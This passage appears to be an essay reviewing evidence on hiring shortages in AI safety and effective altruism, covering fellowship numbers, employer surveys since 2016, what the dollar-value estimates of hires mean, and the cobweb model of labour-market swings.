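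Meanwhile, the number of juniors keeps growing. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS 2026). Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). Mentors presumably do this alongside other work, but a ratio close to one to one shows how much senior attention a fellowship takes. MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting all of them in summer 2022 but 27% for winter 2026. People willing to mentor may therefore be less scarce than people MATS thinks would do it well.

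*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships and found that roughly 80% were still in the field. Based on a review of public evidence, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. If 80% of them stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would be looking for places in a field of a few thousand. That estimate is probably too high, because the 80% covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, Zurek suspects that short and remote programmes do worse, and anyone who completes two fellowships in a year is counted twice. Even if only half stayed, the field would have around 1,000 newcomers, most of whom would need a supervisor.

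### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts researchers into three types, which yams, Jones and colleagues defined in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), based on 31 earlier interviews. (The first author uses a pseudonym.)

- Iterators are strong experimenters. They run many tests quickly and use each result to decide what to try next.
- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment. They choose what to test from their own original view of the problem, and usually take years to become useful.
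- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are better at communicating and at managing people and projects, which raises what their colleagues achieve.

Few people fit one type exactly, and experienced researchers often combine them.

In 2024, safety teams at AI companies most wanted iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also most wanted iterators. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, because their founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Hardly any employer wanted another connector. Most small organisations form around one connector's idea and need other people to carry it out.

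A reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection seems right, because a connector may do the most good by starting a new organisation, and researchers can't interview employers that don't exist yet. yams and colleagues had deliberately left out the needs of new organisations.

A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for managers, not iterators. yams replied that one manager makes room for another five to ten iterators. Many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors". An employer can therefore want five times as many iterators as amplifiers even though each amplifier has a higher marginal value.

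In late 2025, employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. In a comment on the MATS Research report, he added that AI companies were already looking for iterators with exceptionally good judgement about what to study. It is unclear how accurate such forecasts have been. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 disagreed with one another, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report had held up by the time a reader asked.

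### Other recent evidence

In *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours reports on its survey of 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. These leaders found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field, though the newsletter doesn't report how many named each. It also reports that one to three years of policy experience is enough to be useful, and that a short course or fellowship can be enough preparation for someone who already has a relevant skill. That sounds easier than the hiring Teichman describes, but the advice about courses excludes technical research posts.

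BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. Its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they mainly lacked people who could lead work independently and who cared about the risks, and that a strong record in another field could make up for a lack of AI safety experience. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable outsiders is a lack of context, and recommends its own course as the remedy, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its account of the shortage agrees with Teichman's, as does 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which names research management as a substantial bottleneck. But 80,000 Hours' main source is Ryan Kidd, who also advised on Teichman's report.

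Job adverts are a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* breaks the vacancies down by employer. AI companies asked for information security in 49% of their adverts, software engineering in 39% and research in 37%. Nonprofits asked for research in 47%, policy in 30% and outreach in 21%. Employers asked for management in 52% of the 349 leadership posts and research in only 9%. But employers may advertise a post even when suitable people are easy to find. The sample also includes only vacancies that 80,000 Hours chose to list, and many senior posts never appear on a public board.

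Employers may also report a shortage because they fail to recognise people who could do the job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people who run organisations or match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one post. One person involved in hiring routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire. One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

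Most of the 18 professionals came forward after an earlier article about the difficulty of entering AI safety, so they are probably more frustrated than a typical applicant. Employers also had evidence for their caution. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well. The interviews don't show how many good applicants employers miss, but they are a reason to doubt that every vacancy reflects a missing skill.

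### How the answers have changed since 2016

80,000 Hours ran the earliest of these surveys in August 2016 and published it as *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). It followed with *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published the 2019 results. Three CEA staff, Justen, Base and Li, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023. In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations.

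| Year and survey | Who answered | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 80,000 Hours | 16 effective altruism organisations | Which of six roles are you hiring for? | Generalist researchers 63%, web developers 44%, management 44%, operations 38% |
| 2017, 80,000 Hours | 38 people, mostly at effective altruism organisations | Which skills do your organisation and the community need more of? | Good judgement 41 mentions, generalist research 33, management 33, policy 29 |
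| 2018, 80,000 Hours | 37 people, mostly at effective altruism organisations | The same, over five years, choosing up to six skills | Operations 41 mentions, management 37, generalist research 33 |
| 2019, CEA | 33 of 56 people invited | The same as in 2018 | Management, setting priorities, research and policy still high; operations sixth |
| 2023, Justen and colleagues | 19 of 54 AI safety experts | Which groups should AI safety do more to reach? | Information security experts, then academics in machine learning or computer science |
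| 2024, yams and colleagues | 31 people in or close to technical AI safety | Interviews about talent needs | Iterators in most places, amplifiers at growing organisations |
| 2024, Rethink Priorities | 25 people at the forum | How valuable will each skill be to recruit over five years, from 1 to 7? | Leadership and strategy 6.8, philosophical training 3.0 |

The 2017 and 2018 totals combine mentions of what people wanted for their own organisation and for the whole community, so one person could be counted twice.

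Only two of these surveys are about AI safety, and the other five cover effective altruism as a whole, which also includes global health and animal welfare. About five of the 37 respondents to the 2018 survey came from AI companies or institutes devoted to AI. Respondents at the 2024 forum thought, on average, that 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI. The organisers had chosen attendees with a focus on branding and funding decisions, and some were there because they worked in communications or fundraising. The attendees' low ratings for many technical skills are therefore poor evidence about what an AI safety laboratory needs.

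The surveys also asked different questions, which affects their results. In 2016, respondents could choose from only six roles, and policy wasn't one of them, although two respondents wrote it in. 80,000 Hours didn't list information security in 2017 or 2018, so information security may have ranked first in 2023 partly because respondents were asked about it. Justen and colleagues asked about outreach rather than hiring, and told respondents to allow for how hard each group would be to reach. A group could therefore rank low because it was difficult to persuade, even if employers badly needed it.

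In 2018, 23 respondents said effective altruism as a whole needed government and policy experts, but only 7 said their own organisation did. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether the 23 wanted people to join governments, work on policy elsewhere or start new organisations. Someone who trained as a policy expert because of the survey might have found few openings at the organisations surveyed.

In 2017, respondents rated how much a lack of talent and a lack of funding each held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Talent scored 2.5 and funding 1.2. In 2018 the figures were 2.8 and 1.5, and they barely changed in 2019. Employers also put high dollar values on recent hires. But in April 2019, 80,000 Hours wrote that its use of the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was more useful to name the specific skills each problem needed than to talk about talent constraints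 in general.

### What recurs and what doesn't

Respondents in almost every survey report a need for managers and supervisors. In 2016, seven of the 16 organisations wanted managers. When CEA asked in 2019 what else limited their organisations, respondents most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new people. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision, and Teichman heard almost exactly the same thing six years later.

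Some of these sources overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours ran or helped run the surveys from 2016 to 2019, the 2024 forum survey and the 2025 survey. Kidd worked on both sets of MATS interviews. Zurek warns that most of her review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS, and that the part about grantmaking relies heavily on staff at Coefficient Giving. The 2019 answers are the best reason to think the shortage is real, because they came from a largely different group of employers, three years before MATS first took open applications.

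Policy experience also comes up repeatedly, from the written comments in 2016 to the list of hard-to-find people in 2025. In 2023, experts who worked on governance ranked current policymakers second, and those who did technical work ranked them joint third. Employers have wanted researchers throughout, but have described them differently over time. The generalist researchers they wanted from 2016 to 2019 were often people who could weigh up messy questions, such as which global problem is most pressing, while the iterators they wanted in 2024 needed to be good at running machine-learning experiments.

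Philosophers have ranked near the bottom in these surveys, with two mentions in 2017, two in 2018 and a rating of 3.0 in 2024. 80,000 Hours thought most low scores reflected how many people in the community already had the skill. Work with a low score can therefore still be useful, and a very good philosopher might still be worth hiring.

Demand for web developers was much less stable. In 2016, 44% of organisations were looking for one, but a year later nobody named web developers as a need for the community, and only eight people wanted one for their own organisation. 80,000 Hours noted that some employers had hired the people they needed. Operations rose from joint fifth in 2017 to first in 2018, then fell to sixth in 2019, when CEA suggested that the gap might be closing. Recent requests have been for chiefs of staff and senior operations managers rather than operations staff in general.

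The future need for information security is harder to predict. Both the technical and the governance experts ranked it first in 2023, and it appears in nearly half of the AI companies' adverts, but respondents in 2025 did not name security staff among the hardest people to find. Companies may have become better at hiring them, or the people surveyed in 2025 may mostly run organisations that employ few of them. The need could change again as AI models get better at finding security flaws, and Zurek would like to see a good forecast of this.

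For several kinds of work, there is no sound evidence of a shortage or a surplus. Because they had too little data, yams and colleagues left governance organisations out of their results, and Teichman's interviews only partly filled the gap. Little is public about hiring at foundations other than Coefficient Giving. Founders may be scarce, but Zurek found only anecdotes and knows of no incubator that has published evidence of a shortage. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact.

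## What can one person infer from a talent survey?

In talent surveys, employers report which skills they want more of. Someone choosing a career needs to know how much good she would add in a particular job, compared with her other options. An employer who badly wants operations staff can't work that out for her, because the employer doesn't know how good she would be at research. She can't work it out from the survey either, because she doesn't know who else has applied.

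### A wanted skill is not an easy job to get

A shortage may even be a sign that most people can't help fill it, because skills are usually scarce when employers need something unusual. In a 2018 list of misconceptions about "talent gaps", 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical application process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants. An employer three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3% to 30%.

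Much of the mismatch in AI safety is about seniority. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, or about four posts, were clearly open to people early in their careers. Most of the remaining titles didn't indicate seniority, and eight organisations are a small part of the field. Even so, four posts is very few when more than 2,000 people are likely to finish research fellowships this year.

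### What the 2024 dollar figures measure

At the 2024 forum for leaders in effective altruism, Rethink Priorities asked attendees to imagine a typical hiring round at their own organisation and estimate how much money would exactly compensate for leaving the post unfilled. The average was $272,222 for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior one. Attendees also estimated how much would compensate for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and those averages were lower, at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one.

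The larger figures compare hiring the first choice with leaving the post empty. They usually overstate what a successful applicant contributes, because somebody else would have filled the post. The smaller figures compare the first choice with the next-best candidate, so they are closer to what one successful applicant adds for that employer. They are about a third of the larger ones, which means that employers expected their second choice to provide about two-thirds of the first choice's value.

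Even the smaller figures apply only to someone who turns out to be the first choice. An applicant with a one-in-twenty chance of being the first choice adds about $4,400 in expectation by applying for a typical junior post, before subtracting the cost of her time.

They also leave out the second choice's next job. On the junior figures, the second choice would have done work worth $272,222 − $88,737 = $183,485. If he leaves the field, the successful applicant adds $88,737. If he does work worth the same $183,485 in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, she adds $272,222. If the two outcomes are equally likely, she adds about $180,000 on average. In every case she has to subtract the value of what she would have achieved elsewhere.

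The questions didn't specify how long the person would stay. Spread over three years, $88,737 is about $30,000 a year. If the second choice would leave the field, an engineer who could donate $40,000 a year to the same organisation might help it more by donating.

But few employers are average. Rethink Priorities reports that the highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Some of that reflects real differences between organisations. A few very high answers also raise the averages. According to a reply to *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (Ball, 2025), the median gap between first and second choice was $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two later said they had felt rushed.

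Another reader of Ball's post thought employers probably overestimated the gap between their first and second choices, especially for junior roles. Employers have seen their first choice at work but have to guess how the second would have done. Hiring is also imprecise, so a second round with the same applicants and different test questions might produce a different winner. The opposing argument was that employers estimate this gap after a long evaluation. Without one, they might have hired their tenth-best applicant, and the loss could be much greater. That is a reason for employers to evaluate people carefully, but it doesn't widen the gap between the first and second choices. An applicant should therefore adjust the figure downwards.

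### Why the 2017 and 2018 figures are so much larger

Earlier surveys produced figures in the millions in response to a different question. In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey*, organisations estimated how much compensation they would need if a typical recent hire had to stop working "for you or anyone" for three years. The 2017 survey's wording was almost the same.

| Survey | What the employer or community gains or loses | Junior, average | Senior, average |
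|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Loses a recent hire, who can't work for anyone for three years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018 | The same | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Leaves a post unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | Hires the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | Gains a person like a typical hire for the whole community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

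The older questions were about losing an existing employee for three years, during which that person couldn't help anyone else, and they made no allowance for a replacement. The drop from over $7 million to $455,278 therefore doesn't mean that senior staff became less valuable. The last row is as high as the older figures because it covers a person's expected impact over a lifetime, not in one job.

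One answer also more than doubled the 2017 average. Without it, the 80,000 Hours figure for senior hires falls from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. With about 24 respondents, that drop implies an answer of roughly $100 million. The median was $1 million.

High figures can be plausible. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* points out that GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee. Someone who improved its recommendations by a few percent could be worth millions over three years.

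Other explanations have less to do with how good the person is. An existing employee has already been recruited and trained. If hiring takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, that employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally able outsider. An organisation that can easily raise money will also ask for a lot of it before giving anyone up, so a high figure may show only that extra money is of little use to it. 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably inflating the estimates too, and advised people not to rely on them in career decisions. A commenter on *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* asked why 80,000 Hours didn't drop the question, given how much explanation it needed.

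80,000 Hours instead drafted a new question, in which a genie offers an employer either to create an applicant who is as much better than the next-best candidate as the employer's last hire had seemed to be, or to give a sum of money to any organisations the employer names. This wording accounts for both the next-best candidate and the best use of the money anywhere. The 2024 question also accounts for the next-best candidate, but the money still goes to the employer, so organisations with plenty of funding may again have given high answers.

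### Will the shortage last?

Employers often describe what they need over the next year or so, but according to 80,000 Hours' list of misconceptions, someone deciding what to study should think 5 to 20 years ahead. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen some jobs go within about two years from being hard to fill to attracting so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best.

AI may make today's needs an even worse guide. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A student who starts a doctorate because employers want people to run experiments might finish it after that demand has fallen.

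Long training also means years of lost work. In the 2018 survey, the median respondent would have traded their last good hire for two equally able people arriving two years later. If every two years of delay halves a person's value, someone who trains for four years has to become four times as good to make up for the delay. The real loss from waiting is probably smaller, since some respondents had no use for a second person with the same skills. 80,000 Hours put little weight on the result.

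### What the labels cover and who answered

"Operations" covers several kinds of job, so an accountant who reads that operations staff are scarce may be no use to an organisation that needs a programme manager. "Research" is just as vague. Zurek found that people writing about hiring often don't define it, and that it sometimes includes legal and policy research as well as technical work.

The dollar figures have the same problem. In 2018, typical junior hires included research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers, while senior ones included directors of operations, directors of research and chief executives. An average across these jobs isn't an estimate for any one of them. 80,000 Hours gave a more useful description for AI in 2018 when it described people who can run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff and who understand the long-term issues. A conference organiser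 can tell from this that she has only part of what employers want.

Few people answer these surveys, and the organisers invited those who did. Respondents may also have influenced each other. 80,000 Hours suspected that some respondents in 2018 had read the 2017 results first, and noted that people in the community had largely accepted such figures. Similar answers two years running are therefore weaker evidence than similar answers from two independent surveys would be. In 2017, many people also mistakenly answered one of the harder questions with 1/*x* instead of *x*.

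### What does "talent constrained" mean?

80,000 Hours has sometimes called an organisation talent constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to the organisation by taking the job than by earning to give. Whether an organisation meets this definition depends partly on how much its potential staff could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a charity has fifty equally suitable applicants for one post, and each could either do work worth $150,000 a year or donate $20,000. The charity is talent constrained if we compare a hire's work with an empty post, even though it could fill the post immediately. It isn't if we compare that work with what the next applicant would do, and the definition doesn't specify which comparison to make.

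Jon Behar found this definition confusing and proposed that an organisation is talent constrained when it can't reasonably easily hire the people it needs *despite offering competitive pay*. The charity with fifty applicants doesn't qualify. Nor does one that pays half the market rate and gets no suitable applicants, because it should first raise its pay.

80,000 Hours agrees that employers should seriously consider higher pay, but thinks it often won't be enough. Some candidates care little about money, and an employer who pays a newcomer more may have to raise everyone else's salary to be fair. If ten people earn $100,000 each and the organisation raises pay by 10% to attract an eleventh, its salary bill rises from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new person costs $210,000. Experienced people may also want more security. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* argues that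 a 12-month post is a risk for someone with a family and a mortgage, and recommends at least two years of funding.

Behar's definition is more helpful to an applicant, because a well-paid post that stays empty probably has a weak next-best candidate. But the next-best candidate for a badly paid post may also be weak, so someone willing to accept the salary could add just as much there. An organisation can also lack both money and a particular skill, or neither, as 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018.

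### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (February 2026), Nick asked why candidates with excellent credentials struggle to find work on problems that supposedly need more people. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, gave two reasons. These candidates often lack the field knowledge or the exact mix of skills a post requires, and organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff.

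An example from 80,000 Hours' discussion of the dollar figures shows how a shortage of managers can leave a post empty. In the example, three applicants would do work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and managing any one of them takes $100,000 worth of a manager's time. The employer would therefore gain $50,000 from hiring the first, $10,000 from the second and nothing from the third. The second applicant's work is worth 27% less than the first's, but the employer's gain is 80% smaller. If management becomes scarcer and the time costs $120,000, only the first applicant is worth hiring. An employer whose applicants all resemble the second will then leave the post empty, even though they could all do useful work.

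Small organisations also limit how quickly they grow. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) describes them as having a few hiring slots a year and turning away good applicants once those are full. One commenter thought organisations would hire almost anyone who could run a research group or an operations department, because such people need little supervision. Juniors need so much that even a full-time manager couldn't supervise dozens of them. Another commenter suggested calling this a "hiring bottleneck" instead of a talent bottleneck. That name fits AI safety well, since the field has many able juniors and few people to supervise them.

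Nick disagreed, replying that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least training, and that this is ordinary selectiveness. He said that when technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired people who weren't a perfect fit and trained them. The comparison is weak, because a company with thousands of staff can survive hiring mistakes that would badly damage a team of ten. Nick also asked why funders don't spend more on training and middle management if those are what organisations lack. That question is harder to answer, and nobody in the discussion gave a full reply.

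Employers may also overstate a shortage by asking for things that don't matter. Insurance Journal (2019) reported on a review, led by Van Iddekinge, of more than 80 workplace studies from the past 60 years. Employers preferred applicants with similar experience, but in most cases that experience had almost no relationship to how well people did the job. The review used measures such as years of work and number of previous jobs, so it casts doubt on adverts that require a minimum number of years. Only 11 of the 69 posts in the AIS Hiring Snapshot set such a minimum, and the median was four years. The review is weaker evidence against judging candidates by having worked with them or by a trusted colleague's opinion, which AI safety employers rely on heavily.

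The number of applicants can overstate how many suitable competitors a person faces. Ball had applied for about 25 jobs by the time she wrote, each with hundreds of applicants and one with over 1,200. A commenter reckoned that at least 800 of those 1,200 applications were automated or careless. A recruiter at 80,000 Hours reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five hiring rounds.

Employers' actions are better evidence of a shortage than their survey answers. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advertises jobs in a different field, published about 3,000 posts between 2021 and 2024. According to a reply to Ball, it had to repost 18% of the 380 or so that it considered high-impact, but only 2.5% of the others. In AI safety, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that its headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. Employers presumably wouldn't ask for this much help if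 open applications were bringing them the people they wanted. But overly selective employers might also repost jobs or call headhunters, so employers do experience a shortage but may be partly causing it themselves.

### How much should a survey change someone's plans?

A survey mostly helps a person estimate how good the next-best candidate would be. Suppose a graduate would do 10 units of good in research and 6 in operations, and she thinks the next-best candidates would do 9 and 5.5 respectively. If we ignore what those candidates would do instead, she would add 1 unit in research and 0.5 in operations. If a survey persuades her that the next-best operations candidate would do only 4 units, she would add 2 units there and should switch. But if she would also do only 4 units in operations, she would add nothing there, and the survey shouldn't change her mind.

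Surveys therefore deserve most weight when two options look about equally good and the person has most of the skill that employers want, so she can apply within months, before their needs change. Surveys are also more useful if the respondents run the kind of organisation she would join and describe who they want precisely enough for her to judge whether she fits. 80,000 Hours recommends quick tests, such as an application or a few conversations, and keeping a good backup plan.

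She should give a survey much less weight if she would need years of training, and even less once she has an offer. She can then ask the employer how much worse its second choice would be, as a reader of Rethink Priorities' results suggested. Jake Mendel knew that Coefficient Giving had no other candidate, which was much better evidence of what he would add than any average of other employers' guesses.

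## What happens when many people follow the same career advice?

A survey that reports a shortage of operations staff can persuade hundreds of graduates to apply at the same time, which may turn the shortage into a surplus. This may have happened to operations jobs in effective altruism after 2018, and economists have studied similar cycles among engineers and biologists.

### Operations since 2018

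Todd and Duda (2018), in *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, argued that operations was among the most valuable work in the movement. The current version of their article, 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, gives several reasons for the shortage of operations staff. Effective altruism attracted researchers, philosophers and software engineers more readily than organisers. Colleagues took good operations work for granted and noticed only the mistakes. Organisations that had managed with few systems with five staff couldn't do so with 30.

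In 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note saying the need for operations staff had eased. More people in the community had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and employers were finding it easier to hire outsiders. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, and the remaining openings were more competitive. Eli Nathan (2021), in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, noticed that people had largely stopped discussing the subject. Only a few operations jobs opened each year for a community of more than 10,000, so Nathan advised applicants to have a backup plan.

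Around January 2022, someone who had spoken to senior people at three or more organisations asked online whether the shortage of operations staff was worse than ever. A member of Open Philanthropy's hiring staff replied that over the past year people had asked for operations candidates more often than for any other kind, and that more than ten organisations or projects were struggling to find them. 80,000 Hours thought the shortage might have returned after easing by early 2020.

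But a recruiter who had hired operations staff for two organisations had never seen a shortage. A hiring round produced two or three highly skilled candidates in 2018 and about ten by 2022. After reading the other replies, the recruiter accepted that many employers were having more trouble hiring.

Complaints about hiring returned in 2026. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek counted at least three posts in mid-April alone about the difficulty of hiring operations staff and field-builders, and found that senior people were especially scarce.

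### Too many recruits, more jobs or a vague label?

If readers of the 2018 article rushed into operations, that would explain why the posts became crowded so quickly. Many of these jobs need little formal training, so readers could apply within months. 80,000 Hours gave the article some of the credit, but didn't publish the number of applicants before and after it. Eli Nathan describes community members as generally uninterested in operations or unqualified for it, which is evidence against a rush. If he is right, outsiders must have filled many of the posts.

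Growth in demand explains the 2022 shortage better than a rush into operations does. For a rush to have caused it, people would have had to leave operations afterwards, or stop preparing for it, and nobody in the discussion reported that. 80,000 Hours later added that increased funding in 2021 and 2022 had created a need for more operations staff, and Open Philanthropy's hiring staff also saw older organisations expanding while new ones started. Growth probably explains much of the 2026 shortage too. According to 80,000 Hours, some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and organisations will need managers before they can use the money.

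But growth can't explain why one recruiter had ten strong candidates per round while others struggled. They may have been hiring for different jobs. One participant in the 2022 discussion, who had worked in operations at an AI research centre for two years, rated the need for each kind of job out of 10. Chiefs of staff and personal assistants scored 9, people managers 8, chief operating officers and project managers 7, and junior project managers 5. The recruiter thought location also mattered, because both organisations let staff work from anywhere, while others wanted people in expensive cities such as San Francisco.

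The most likely explanation is that junior posts filled up after 2018, and growing organisations then created senior posts that few people had the experience to take. Someone who started a junior operations job in 2020 could have had six years' experience by 2026. If the 2020 note discouraged people from taking junior operations jobs, it may have made the current shortage of senior staff slightly worse, even though it was accurate when 80,000 Hours wrote it.

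### The cobweb model

Three years before the operations article, 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015) explained how a shortage can lead to a surplus. Suppose employers suddenly want more engineers. Training takes years, so wages rise. Many students see the high wages and start engineering degrees, but when they graduate there are too many engineers and wages fall. New students then avoid engineering until engineers are scarce again. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

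A simple version has two equations. Let *L*ₜ be the number of engineers in period *t* and *w*ₜ their wage, with each period lasting as long as a degree. Then

*w*ₜ = *a* − *b* × *L*ₜ

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *c* + *d* × *w*ₜ.

Employers pay less when engineers are plentiful, and *b* measures how much less. Students choose based on today's wage but enter the job market one period later, and *d* measures how strongly they respond to the wage. So the gap between the actual number of engineers and the number that would balance the market is multiplied by −*b* × *d* each period, which turns a shortage into a surplus and back again. These swings shrink if *b* × *d* is less than 1 and grow if it is more.

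In the table below, *a* is 180 and *b* is 1, with engineers in thousands and wages in thousands of dollars. Under the weak response, *c* is 60 and *d* is 0.5. Under the strong response, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1.2. Both markets would balance at 100,000 engineers earning $80,000, but demand has just risen and there are only 80,000 engineers.

| Period | Engineers, weak response | Wage | Engineers, strong response | Wage |
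|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 110.0 | 70.0 | 124.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 108.8 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 77.5 | 134.6 | 45.4 |

With the weak response, the shortage of 20,000 becomes a surplus of 10,000 and then a shortage of 5,000. With the strong response, each error is bigger than the one before. Real swings can't grow like this for long, partly because most engineers stay in the profession when wages fall, so one class of graduates changes the total only a little.

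The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* points out that a market settles faster if students look ahead or if some workers can enter without long training. Since the United States expanded its temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, for example, employers have been able to bring in foreign engineers within about a year. Effective altruism organisations may also have sped up adjustment by hiring operations staff from outside the community.

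### Do students look ahead?

The best-known evidence for the cobweb model comes from American engineers. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used figures from 1948 to 1972 to estimate how enrolment and salaries affect each other. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, sets out the equations:

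*E*ₜ = *a*₁*S*ₜ − *a*₂*A*ₜ + *a*₃*E*ₜ₋₁

*S*ₜ = −*c*₀*G*ₜ + *c*₁*R*ₜ + *c*₂*D*ₜ.

Here *E* is the number of first-year engineering students, *S* is the starting salary for engineers, and *A* is pay in other professions. *G* is the number of new engineering graduates, *R* is spending on research and development, and *D* is the output of durable goods such as machinery. A large graduating class lowers starting salaries, which discourages the next group of students from entering engineering.

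Enrolment did swing widely. It rose from about 30,000 in 1950 to 79,000 in 1957, fell to 65,000 in 1962 and recovered to 80,000 in 1965. It dropped to 52,000 by 1973, then peaked at 115,000 in 1982. Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and got very similar results. He then extended it to 1984 and used it to predict 103,059 new students for 1985, and 103,225 enrolled. His prediction for 1986 was about 3% too low.

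That fit is impressive, but research spending also rose and fell over these years, and from 1948 to 1972 it alone explained 94% of the variation in engineers' starting salaries. Students may therefore have been responding more to real changes in demand than to their own earlier mistakes. Syverson also notes that a rush of students needn't end in a surplus if demand grows fast enough to absorb them. Not every profession with long training has such cycles. A 1977 study by the economist Peter Pashigian found that the number of lawyers adjusted too slowly for the cobweb model to fit.

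Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering students look ahead. An earlier version of their work, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, used data from a national population survey, the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation. One equation in its model related wages to the number of engineers and to demand. Another related the number of new students to the earnings they expected, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's entrants. A third updated the size of the workforce by adding entrants and subtracting people who left. A fourth calculated expected earnings over a career.

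Ryoo and Rosen tried models in which students based these expectations on current wages alone (as in the cobweb model), past wages, future wages, or both past and future wages. The forward-looking versions fitted the data reasonably well. Students responded strongly to career prospects, but fewer enrolled when many others were already studying engineering. If students anticipate competition in this way, enrolment should swing less than in the cobweb model.

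The two theories are hard to tell apart because both predict that large classes will discourage new students. Even a slump after a boom doesn't prove that students were short-sighted. Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006), in *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market*, estimated that if students formed the best forecasts they could, the number of graduates would rise after a one-off increase in research funding, then fall below its usual level for a long time.

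Biomedical researchers seem to have been less able to see ahead. The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, from $13.7 billion to $28.1 billion. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was associated with about 3.4% more new graduate students in the same year. Each extra student place the NIH funded brought in about one more student. Many of these students finished their degrees just as the funding stopped growing, and from 2006 universities generally produced more new PhDs than there were new jobs.

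That study has only 12 years of data, so its estimates are less reliable than those for engineers. But there is good reason to expect PhD students to forecast worse, because biomedical doctorates typically take more than five years and, as the National Academies point out, a fall in demand may not show up in the data until years after it begins.

### Twenty vacancies and a thousand readers

Many people can also make the same choice at once, before seeing what the others decide. Suppose 1,000 people read that an important job has 20 vacancies. If 5% of them retrain, 50 people compete for 20 posts. If everyone who retrains is good enough and nobody else applies, the right share to retrain is 2%. If only half of those who retrain reach the required standard, the right share is 4%.

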